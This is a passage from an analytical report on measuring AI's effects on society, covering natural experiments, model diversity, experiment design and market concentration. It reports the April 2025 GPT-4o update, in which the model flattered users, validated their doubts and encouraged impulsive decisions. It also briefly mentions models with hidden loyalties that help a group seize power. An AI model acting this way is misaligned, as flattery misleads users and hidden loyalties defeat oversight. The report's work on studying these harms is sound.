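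Stack Overflow had been losing activity for years, and many users disliked its strict moderation. These problems explain part of the long decline, but not why it accelerated relative to the other sites just after ChatGPT appeared. The comparison assumes that the sites would otherwise have followed similar trends, which is doubtful for Russian sites in the year after the invasion of Ukraine. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT allows another kind of comparison. ChatGPT had few rivals then, so the Stack Overflow estimate comes close to the effect of a single product. The same study today would measure the combined effect of all chatbots and coding assistants.

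The evidence about Wikipedia is weaker. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported in *New User Trends on Wikipedia* that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent compared with the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall to generative AI, including search engines that answer questions directly, and to the popularity of social video among young people. There is no comparison group to separate these causes. The figure also depends on recognising automated visitors, and the foundation had revised its figures after finding that an apparent surge in readers came largely from disguised bots.

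People who visit Wikipedia less may still see the same facts in a search engine. The danger is that people who never visit do not become editors or donors. The number of active editors and the time they take to correct errors would therefore be better measures of Wikipedia's health than page views.

For search, researchers can at least compare results pages with and without an AI summary. Pew found that people clicked an ordinary link on 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025). They clicked a source inside the summary on only 1 per cent of visits. Google disputed the method. The difference could also arise because Google shows summaries mostly for questions with short answers, which would lead to fewer clicks anyway. Randomly hiding the summary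 for some users would settle this, but only Google could easily do so on a large scale.

Traffic to news sites changes for many reasons. Visits from Google search fell by about a third between November 2024 and November 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat in the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026*. AI summaries spread during that year, but the US presidential election may have raised traffic in November 2024, and Google also changes how it ranks sites. Even if the summaries caused the entire fall, little of it might depend on the model behind them, because a less capable model that gave acceptable short answers could have kept just as many readers on Google's page.

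### Grading disinformation by its potential for harm

A count of false items is weak evidence of what people believe. Persuasion experiments and chat-log studies of distorted beliefs measure effects on individuals, but neither covers fabricated videos that spread on social media. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) assessed 112 such items, mostly videos and images, which the charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. In total, the items had been viewed tens of millions of times.

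The assessors considered whether an item created a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believed it to cause a particular kind of harm, and whether those people had the means and motivation to act on it. They also required evidence that similar claims had caused similar harm before. On this basis, they judged that 46 items had substantial potential to cause or contribute to harm, for example through fraud, bad health decisions or violent unrest, and that the other 66 had little or none.

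| Main reason for little or no potential | Items |
|---|---|
| Only slightly inaccurate | 17 |
| Unimportant subject | 19 |
| Too few people believed it | 24 |
| Believers lacked the means and motivation to act | 6 |

Grading fakes by potential harm is clearly better than treating them all as equally serious. But fact-checkers choose claims that seem important or widely shared, so the results do not show that 41 per cent of all AI disinformation is harmful. The grades also estimate only potential harm, and do not compare each item with what its maker could have produced without AI. The fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases. Only two items were chatbot text, so the study provides almost no evidence about errors people encounter in private conversations.

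The study also shows how labelling can distort attribution. A watermark or similar mark appeared on 36 items and identified the tool on 28 of them. Google's Gemini accounted for 18, but 13 of those had only an invisible watermark that Google's own detection system can read. If Google marks its output more consistently than other companies do, counting marks will overstate its tools' share of disinformation and penalise Google for making its output easier to trace.

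### Monoculture and the loss of variety

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that competing employers who rank job applicants with the same algorithm can make worse hires overall than if each had relied on its own judgement, even when the algorithm is more accurate than any of them. Each employer gains by switching to the algorithm, but when they all switch, they lose the benefit of independent opinions.

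For a simpler example, suppose two employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. A good applicant then has a 4 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of being rejected by both. If both employers adopt the same algorithm, and it wrongly rejects only 10 per cent of good applicants, each makes half as many mistakes, but the chance of being rejected by both rises to 10 per cent. Similarly, when someone checks one chatbot's answer with another, agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

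AI can reduce the variety of writing rather than its accuracy. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which people wrote very short stories, some with access to ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories by people with access to AI ideas as more creative and better written, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But those stories were also more similar to one another.

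Suppose ten people write stories for an anthology. Without AI, each story scores 5 out of 10 for quality, and the anthology has eight plots, two of which appear twice. With AI, each story scores 6, and seven stories share one plot while the other three each have their own. Every writer produces a better story, and anyone who reads only one story is better off. But the number of plots falls from eight to four, and the chance that two randomly chosen stories share a plot rises from 4 per cent (2 of 45 pairs) to 47 per cent (21 of 45). A writer who gave up AI alone would lose a point for quality and add at most one plot, so no writer has much reason to do it.

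Those writers all used GPT-4, which is now an old model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models would give more variety. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the answers, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79 per cent of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was still 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

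Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with answers to unrelated requests, whose similarity is only about 0.1. Two answers to the same request share a subject and vocabulary, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that their similarity was typically 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. The original answers still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did, so some of the effect remained. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river.

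But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may only be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most came from AI. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares 23 models with people in 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. This is better evidence that models narrow the range of answers. If AI wrote some of the answers attributed to people, the true gap is probably larger.

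Less variety can also be harmless or even useful. Holzwarth and colleagues found that the vocabulary of papers from non-English-speaking countries has become more like that of papers from English-speaking ones, which may mean that more scientists can write fluent English. A test of variety should therefore count ideas as well as compare wording.

### Whether a model's own variety is a valid measure

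A developer can easily measure how much a model repeats itself, but whether the result predicts variety in a society depends on the other models. Suppose models A and B each have half of all users. Each model gives its most common idea to 80 per cent of its users and gives each of the rest an idea that nobody else receives. Two users of A then get the same idea 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), whatever B produces. The table shows how often two people chosen at random from the whole population would get the same idea.

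| Situation | A and B have the same favourite | A and B have different favourites |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 64% | 32% |
| A's provider makes it give every user a different idea | 16% | 16% |
| A's provider withdraws it and all its users move to B | 64% | 64% |

A's score for its own variety is the same in both columns, but the population has twice as much repetition in the first. Making A fully varied (the version effect) reduces repetition by 48 percentage points in the first column and 16 in the second. Withdrawing A has no effect on repetition in the first column and doubles it in the second. A's provider could also halve repetition in the first column by giving A a different favourite, which would not change A's own score.

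This is because most pairs of people do not both use the same model. If a model has a share *s* of users, both members of a random pair use it with probability *s*², and exactly one does with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). For a share of 30 per cent, these are 9 and 42 per cent, so the model's similarity to its rivals affects more than four times as many pairs as its own repetitiveness.

The multilingual results suggest that competition between three models would recover about a third of the variety lost when everyone uses the same one. With market shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, two people would have a 38 per cent chance of using the same model, and the average similarity between their answers would be 0.38 × 0.857 + 0.62 × 0.750, or about 0.79. It would be 0.857 if everyone used one model and 0.657 without AI. This estimate treats the similarity scale as proportional to variety and assumes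 that everyone makes the same request and accepts the first answer.

Real users ask for different things and rewrite what they get, which should preserve more variety than these tests suggest. Changing the wording of a request can also reduce repetition. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unexpected or less typical metaphors, the share of classifiable answers using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. A company could put such an instruction into its product without changing the model.

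The variety in a model's output is therefore a valid measure of repetition among its users, and a useful way to compare two versions of the model if rival models stay the same. To estimate the model's effect on a society, an evaluator also needs to know how similar its output is to that of other models on the same requests, and each model's share of use. Outsiders can measure the similarity by querying the models, but only the providers have accurate figures for use. Even with these measurements, the similarity between models A and B can't be attributed to either one alone. If B's developer trained it on A's output, one might assign more of the responsibility to B, but either provider could reduce the repetition by changing its own model.

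## Isolating one model: bans, outages, updates and staged releases

General-purpose models reached the same occupations and readers at about the same time, so researchers can learn little about any one model from employment records and web pages. But occasionally one model disappears, breaks down or changes suddenly while its rivals stay the same. Researchers can treat this as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes access to something for one group but not for a similar group.

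### Difference-in-differences

Researchers usually analyse a natural experiment with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. Suppose a provider releases a new version of its chatbot in the north of a country but not in the south, and surveys record how many adults believe a certain false claim about a medicine.

| | Before | After | Change |
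|---|---|---|---|
| North (new version) | 10% | 13% | +3 points |
| South (old version) | 12% | 14% | +2 points |

The estimated effect of the new version is 3 − 2 = 1 percentage point. Someone who looked only at the north would blame the version for all 3 points, while comparing the two regions only afterwards would lead them to conclude that it had made people better informed.

The subtraction is valid only if the belief would have spread equally fast in both regions without the release. Researchers can check whether the two regions moved in parallel beforehand, but this does not guarantee that they would have continued to. Nothing else that affects the belief, such as a local health scare, can happen in only one region at the same time. The release must also not affect the south. If northerners' posts on social media raised the southern figure by half a point, the true effect in the north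 would be 1.5 points, but the method would still give 1.

Even a valid estimate applies only to whatever changed, which may be a model, a product or the arrival of AI in general.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Several researchers studied what programmers did during those four weeks, because GitHub, a site where people store and share code, keeps a public record of its users' activity.

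Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it. They found no clear effect on overall output. Less experienced Italian users were about 10 per cent more likely to produce any output on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), emphasised a two-day fall in software releases instead.

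Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Code*. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and matched the Italians with similar users in the other two countries. During the ban, the Italians' output fell by 6.4 per cent, and the output of the least experienced quarter fell by 15.2 per cent.

The short length of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study cannot fully explain why its results differ from those of Bonabi and colleagues. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the earlier study was too short to capture the effects of losing ChatGPT, but in their own weekly estimates the largest fall, about 8 per cent, came in the first week of the ban, the same week that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and defined inexperience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether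 a user produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted contributions. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they used counts. Neither estimate deserves much confidence if reasonable choices of method can reverse the sign of the effect.

The teams even disagree about whether Italians could use other chatbots. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues write that neither had launched in Europe. GitHub Copilot was available throughout, but few people seem to have switched to it, because Bonabi and colleagues found that the ban had similar effects for programming languages that Copilot fully supported and for those it did not. Some Italians evaded the ban, judging by a jump in searches for VPNs, which can disguise a user's location. If a fifth of users did so, the measured effect would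 be four-fifths of the true effect.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, used the ban to study financial analysts. They compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same company, so news about the company could not explain the difference. They ran AI detectors on the analysts' reports and confirmed that AI use had fallen. During the ban, the Italians issued fewer and less accurate forecasts, and the gap between buying and selling prices for the shares widened.

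The ban isolated ChatGPT, a product that already ran on more than one model. These users had so few substitutes that the ban's effect on them was close to that of having no chatbot at all. A similar ban now would measure something much closer to the removal effect, because most people would move to another service. Losing a tool is also not simply the reverse of gaining one. The least experienced programmers had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, perhaps because they had organised their work around ChatGPT.

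### Freelance work after a release

A release can also be a natural experiment if it affects some people much more than others. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), studies of online freelancing commonly compare occupations that AI affects strongly with other occupations, before and after a tool appears. Freelancers' contracts are short, so clients can change whom they hire within weeks.

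Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected occupations, and earned 5.2 per cent less. After the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022, designers and artists got 2.1 per cent fewer jobs and also earned 5.2 per cent less. The true losses may be larger, because the data exclude freelancers who had closed their accounts by April 2023.

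*Who Is AI Replacing?* reports much bigger effects. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, clients posted 21 per cent fewer writing and coding jobs relative to jobs that need more manual work, and image generators led to a 17 per cent fall in related job posts. According to The Decoder, the study used 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023. Its estimates are not directly comparable with those of Hui and colleagues, who measured jobs per freelancer over a shorter period. As in the payroll comparisons, people who change occupations may inflate both studies' estimates.

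Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, found that translators lost work and income after ChatGPT's release while web developers gained both. They then studied GPT-4's release as a second event and added eleven more freelance markets. Some markets gained after both releases, some lost after both, and some gained after the first and lost after the second. None lost after the first and gained after the second. Qiao and colleagues propose that better AI helps freelancers by making their work cheaper, until it becomes good enough for clients to use instead of them.

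This comparison of two releases comes closest to measuring how a new version of a model affects employment. But GPT-4 came out only a few months after ChatGPT, when use was growing quickly, so a market that declined after the second release might have declined anyway as more clients discovered the first version.

The other results mostly measure the effect of a new kind of AI arriving. DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared within months of each other, and Hui and colleagues study them together, so their estimate cannot separate the effects of the two. ChatGPT had few rivals at first, but its release drew attention to AI in general.

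Later studies of releases have the same limitation. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses in which AI could easily do the students' work with other courses, before and after autumn 2022. Since then the models, the number of students using them and the instructors' rules have all changed, so the comparison measures the combined effect of AI's arrival and universities' response to it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the source of the 180 per cent rise in coding activity described earlier, has more detailed evidence, with records of which tools more than 100,000 developers used. The 180 per cent is the cumulative effect with autonomous agents, compared with 40 per cent for autocomplete and 140 per cent with interactive agents. Each later generation of products also used better models, so the figures combine the effects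 of product changes and model improvements.

### Outages

Outages are useful because they start without warning and happen repeatedly. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), for instance, estimates how relying on ChatGPT affects learning from the seconds of downtime that overlapped with a student's work on a question. The student's ability had no bearing on which questions the outages affected.

Two studies of share trading apply the same idea to a market-wide outcome. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, examined eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023 and found a significant fall in trading volume. The size of the fall is less clear, because two articles about the paper from SMU, the researchers' university in Singapore, give different figures. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at roughly 10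 per cent, and the other article at roughly 6 per cent. Either would be surprisingly large, since it implies that at least that share of trading depended, directly or indirectly, on one chatbot within a year of its launch. The fall began only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information and not to place orders.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 outages in 2023 and 2024, focusing on individual investors. For each share, it compared every five-minute interval during an outage with the same time of day over the previous five trading days. Individual investors' trading volume was 5.6 per cent lower during outages. Share prices also moved together less, with a single common factor explaining 11.4 per cent of the variation in returns during outages, compared with 17 per cent at normal times. Market-wide volatility fell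 by 27.5 per cent.

Both papers find that prices moved less when ChatGPT was down, but they explain this differently. Cheng and colleagues think well-informed investors were trading less, and they associate AI-assisted trading with more informative prices in the long run. The other paper, by He, suggests that ChatGPT gives many people the same idea at once, so their mistakes no longer cancel out. Its evidence is that when ChatGPT was working, prices followed individual investors' selling for a few minutes and then reversed within days, which is a sign of overreaction. This pattern weakened during outages, although some of the estimates are only marginally significant. Both explanations could be right, since the fall in trading that Cheng and colleagues found was larger among institutions than among individuals.

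These studies isolate one product's effect on an outcome that includes the effects investors have on one another. Their main limitation is that the interruptions are short. A two-hour interruption can affect trading, but it will not reveal much about employment or trust in the news, and people may wait for the service to return. Some investors may also have switched to other AI tools, which would make the estimates too small.

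Researchers now have more outages to study. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that days with major disruption across four leading AI apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and that Claude accounted for 39 of those 51. If providers shared hourly usage figures, researchers could measure how many of a service's users move to a rival during each outage, which every estimate of the effect of removing a model requires.

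### A writing tool that reached Australia late

The petition site Change.org added an AI writing tool in 2023 and gave all users in the United States, Britain and Canada access eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay as a natural experiment, with 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024. During those eleven weeks, the tool used a single OpenAI model with a fixed set of instructions.

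Access made the median petition 54 words longer, an increase of 49 per cent. Petitions also became more alike, with average similarity rising by 0.056 from 0.240. Independent raters thought petitions produced with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive. But the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days did not rise. The estimated change was −2.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval −6.4 to +1.3).

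One possible reason is that petitions compete for attention. A more persuasive petition may attract more signatures when only its author has the tool, but not when every other petition has improved too. A trial that gave the tool to a few randomly chosen users could therefore have found a benefit that disappeared on general release.

This design isolates one model inside one product more cleanly than the studies of bans or outages do, although it compares the model with having no tool on the site rather than with a different model. It also relies heavily on Australia, which held a national referendum that October that may have affected how Australians used petitions. Corpus and colleagues got consistent results when they added New Zealand and India to the comparison.

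Change.org had also tested the tool on some of its users for the previous 26 weeks. This might have allowed an even better comparison within countries, but Corpus and colleagues had to leave those weeks out because they did not know which users had access.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Updating an existing model comes closest to isolating the effect of a model version, because the product and most of its users stay the same. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it too eager to flatter and agree (sycophantic). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the case in unusual detail.

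The update combined several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

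OpenAI had tested it in three main ways. Its offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". In A/B tests, which compare a small group of users given a new version with everyone else, people seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results and released it despite the testers' concerns.

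The A/B test failed because OpenAI measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a harmful change could look like an improvement on these measures. Random assignment makes two groups comparable but doesn't ensure that the chosen outcomes capture harm, so testing many more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly noticed the model's flattery, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* later described replies that endorsed harmful ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By 30 April, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) had heard from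 several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI has not published an estimate of how the update affected those people. Nobody knows how many became more confident in a false belief, quarrelled with a relative or stopped taking a medicine because of it. The company could have compared conversations before, during and after the update to see how the model's replies changed and whether users came back more often. It could also have surveyed the two groups from the A/B test a month later. Outsiders could do neither. They also couldn't compare ChatGPT users who had the update with users who didn't, because almost everyone received it within two days.

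### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then restored it after users objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Research on the two withdrawals has so far focused on what users said.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o. In these posts, people described what they valued about their long use of GPT-4o and disputed whether its successors were adequate replacements. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had built their working methods around the model and resented losing the choice. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected similar reactions in Japanese and English, including from someone who had cried all morning. These studies are good evidence that some people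 were attached to a particular model. But people who post under a campaign's hashtag are not typical users, and a post records how someone felt that day, so these studies don't show how users were sleeping or working months later.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested GPT-4o against its successors for psychological safety. The paper reports no known earlier published study that had measured the claims behind the campaign. Its main conclusion, that empathy is not what changed, is about the models' replies and doesn't cover what happened to the people who lost GPT-4o.

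Researchers could have used the two weeks' notice to survey the well-being of GPT-4o's regular users and of people who preferred other models, and surveyed both groups again afterwards. A difference-in-differences analysis would remove any lasting difference between the groups, such as greater loneliness among GPT-4o's users, but not distress that the announcement had already caused by the first survey.

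Two details in Wu's history of the model would complicate such a study. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Some people who believed they were confiding in GPT-4o were therefore getting replies from another model, in the conversations that matter most for well-being. Also, the most recent fixed copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI makes available to outside developers dates from November 2024, so outsiders cannot rerun tests on the later version that people were campaigning to keep.

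### An experiment that a provider could run

A provider can run its own experiment instead of waiting for an accidental one. It could give a new version to randomly chosen users, keep the others on the old one for a few months, and compare outcomes between the two groups. This would directly estimate the effect of the new version relative to the old one, provided that the outcomes included more than ratings.

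For a yes-or-no outcome, the earlier rule of thumb for sample size becomes *n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people per group, where *p* is the normal rate of the outcome and *d* is the change the experiment should be able to detect. The 16 comes from two conventions, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which together require the true difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error. That standard error is the square root of 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so solving for *n* gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

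| Normal rate | Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 14,400 |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 158,400 |
| 1% | 0.01 points | 15.8 million |
| 1% | 0.001 points | 1.6 billion |

A large provider could easily reach the sample size in the second row. Two groups of 158,000 would together have been about one in 1,600 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. Outsiders work with far smaller samples. Contractor and Reyes ran a randomised experiment on AI and learning with 210 students. With that many people split into two equal groups, researchers can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is far larger than the effect most population-scale harms would have on an individual. Even at $10 a person, recruiting 317,000 people would cost more than $3 million.

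No experiment could detect the effect in the last row by comparing rates. Suppose the GPT-4o update reached 100 million people and led one in 100,000 of them to stop taking a medicine, when 1 per cent would have stopped anyway. The update would then have caused 1,000 people to stop.

Collecting the outcomes is harder than assigning the versions, because the provider has no record of what happens after a conversation ends. If the provider relied on a survey and 5 per cent of people answered, it would have to invite more than three million people in each group. The results would also be misleading if the new version affected who answered, for instance by making satisfied users more willing to respond.

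Companies already run such experiments at work. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), Alibaba gave randomly chosen customer-service agents access to an AI assistant. Not all of them used it, so the researchers separately estimated the effect of having access and the effect of use among agents who used it because they had access. Use cut the share of dissatisfied customers by 5.4 percentage points, from 35 per cent, but barely changed how many customers contacted customer service again within three days, the study's objective measure of service quality. If Alibaba had recorded only satisfaction, it would have overestimated how much the assistant helped. The experiment compared the assistant with no assistant, not with another model, so it isolates the effect of the product rather than of the model.

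Incomplete use also makes effects harder to detect. If only a third of the people given access use the tool, the difference between the groups shrinks to a third, and the experiment needs nine times as many people. It is also hard to keep the control group from using AI. METR (2026) had trouble with both selection and compliance in a randomised study of software developers, and is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. A provider that compares two versions of its own model avoids much of this trouble, because neither group has to go without AI.

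### Spillovers and random regions

Randomising individual users fails when one person's version affects other people. Suppose 1,000 applicants compete for 100 jobs, and a provider gives half of them a version that writes better applications. If that half gets 60 of the jobs and the other half gets 40, their success rates are 12 and 8 per cent, so the version appears to raise a person's chances by 4 percentage points. But if everyone had it, the average chance would still be 10 per cent, because there would still be only 100 jobs.

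With beliefs, the bias is usually in the opposite direction. If users of a new version repeat its errors to friends who use the old one, both groups end up misinformed, and the difference between them understates the harm.

Randomising whole regions, or other groups large enough to contain most of the spillovers, largely avoids this problem. But the effective sample size then depends on the number of regions and hardly at all on the number of people. Suppose 1 per cent of people have the bad outcome on average, but the rate varies between regions with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 0.1 percentage points would then take 144 regions in each arm of the trial, by the rule 16/*d*² with *d* = 0.1/0.3.

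Difference-in-differences greatly reduces the number of regions needed. If the provider compares how much each region's rate has changed since before the release, and those changes vary by only 0.1 points, 16 regions per group are enough. But rates for a whole region include people who do not use the model. If 30 per cent of residents use it, and only they are affected, an effect of 0.1 points per user becomes 0.03 points for the region, and the provider needs about 178 regions per group. That many regions would have to be fairly small, and effects spread easily between small regions because people commute between them, firms sell across their borders, and everyone reads the same national news.

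A compromise is to randomise whole schools or companies. This would measure the effects colleagues have on one another, such as a team that stops hiring juniors, but not the effect of one company taking customers from another.

Slow effects are also hard to attribute to one model. Employers may need years to reorganise their work, while OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. Both versions being compared would be obsolete before employment responded. A provider could keep some regions permanently one update behind the rest, but this would estimate the average effect of a series of updates, not the effect of any one of them.

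### Objections to experimenting on users

If a provider has good reason to suspect that a new version harms people, it should fix the version before running an experiment on them. When the effect is uncertain, however, the alternative to an experiment is usually to give the version to everybody. If a new version harmed one extra person in a thousand, a trial with 158,000 people would harm about 158 of them. Releasing it to 50 million would harm 50,000, and without a comparison group the provider might never find out.

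That argument justifies staging a release, which providers already do, but not following people's health or employment without their agreement. Asking for consent introduces bias because those who agree may differ from those who refuse, but if the provider asks before assigning versions, the two groups that receive them are still comparable. An independent committee could exclude children and set a threshold of harm at which the experiment stops.

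After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it might add a phase in which volunteers try a model before release. Volunteers may well notice a change in tone that the company's own tests miss. But if all the volunteers receive the new version, nobody can estimate its effect from their reports, because there is no comparable group using the old version.

The commercial objections are probably the greater obstacle. A long experiment delays an improvement for some customers, who may leave for a competitor, and the campaign to keep GPT-4o suggests that many would care which version they got. Running two versions also costs more than running one. Most importantly, a provider that measures harm, rather than only satisfaction, creates a document that a claimant's lawyer can use. As with usage data, a requirement that applied to every provider would weaken this objection.

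## Measuring concentration of power

Randomly giving some users a new version of a model can show whether it misleads them, but not whether its provider is becoming too powerful. Concentration of power is the hardest population-scale harm to locate in a model, because the same weights have different effects depending on who owns, controls or can use them. For example, a model that is very good at finding compromising material in public records would get the same test scores whoever had access to it. But it may make government more honest if journalists, courts and every political party can use it, whereas it could help the president blackmail opponents if only the president's office can.

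Power could become concentrated in at least three ways. A few firms could dominate the AI market and use their wealth, and other people's dependence on them, to gain political influence. A small group could use AI to seize control of a state, or to entrench control it already has. Or most people could gradually lose economic and political leverage as companies and governments come to need them less.

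| Route | What researchers could measure | Where they would have to look |
|---|---|---|
| Market dominance | Shares of model use, computing power and chip supply; how easily customers can switch | Whole markets |
| Seizing or entrenching control | Who can use unreleased or unrestricted models, and who has to approve it; whether a model refuses to help or has a hidden loyalty | Companies, governments and armed forces, as well as the model |
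| Gradual loss of leverage | Labour's share of income; decisions and spending that people have handed over to AI | Whole countries |

### Market dominance and the Herfindahl index

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares. If three companies each own one model, and the models have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of users, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400, or 3,800 points. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. US agencies now treat a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) explains that the threshold was 2,500 under their 2010 guidelines.

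The index can change a great deal while the models stay the same. If the owner of model A (50 per cent) bought the owner of model C (20 per cent), the index would rise from 3,800 to 5,800. If the owner of A instead published A's weights, and 50 independent companies each served a fiftieth of A's users, the index would fall to 1,350.

Dividing the index among models doesn't work well either. The square of A's share accounts for two-thirds of the 3,800 points, but withdrawing A would make the market more concentrated. If 90 per cent of A's users switched to B and C in proportion to those models' existing shares, B would have 60 per cent of the remaining users and C 40 per cent, raising the index to 5,200. Withdrawing B or C would also raise the index, so each of the three models reduces concentration when judged by the effect of removing it.

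Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for successive stages of AI production.

| Market | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory | 8,100 | 1.2 |
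| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

By these figures, public debate has focused on the least concentrated market. A government that controls the only source of an essential component can stop production everywhere else, and Akimitsu considers this a greater danger than high prices. National competition authorities can do little when the supplier is abroad.

The cloud figure of 1,410 is a minimum because it sums the squared market shares of only the three largest providers. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts Amazon at 29 per cent, Microsoft at 20 and Google at 13. If no other provider had more than 4 per cent, the rest of the market would add at most about 150 points. According to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, the three leaders' combined share rose from 63 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 67 per cent in the second quarter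 of 2026. But they are also competing with one another. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that Google gained three percentage points in a year while Amazon lost three, and that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time.

Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed. Those chips give Nvidia a competitor, which lowers concentration among chip designers, but they also make Google a major owner of models, cloud services and chips at once. Separate indices for the three markets do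 not capture this.

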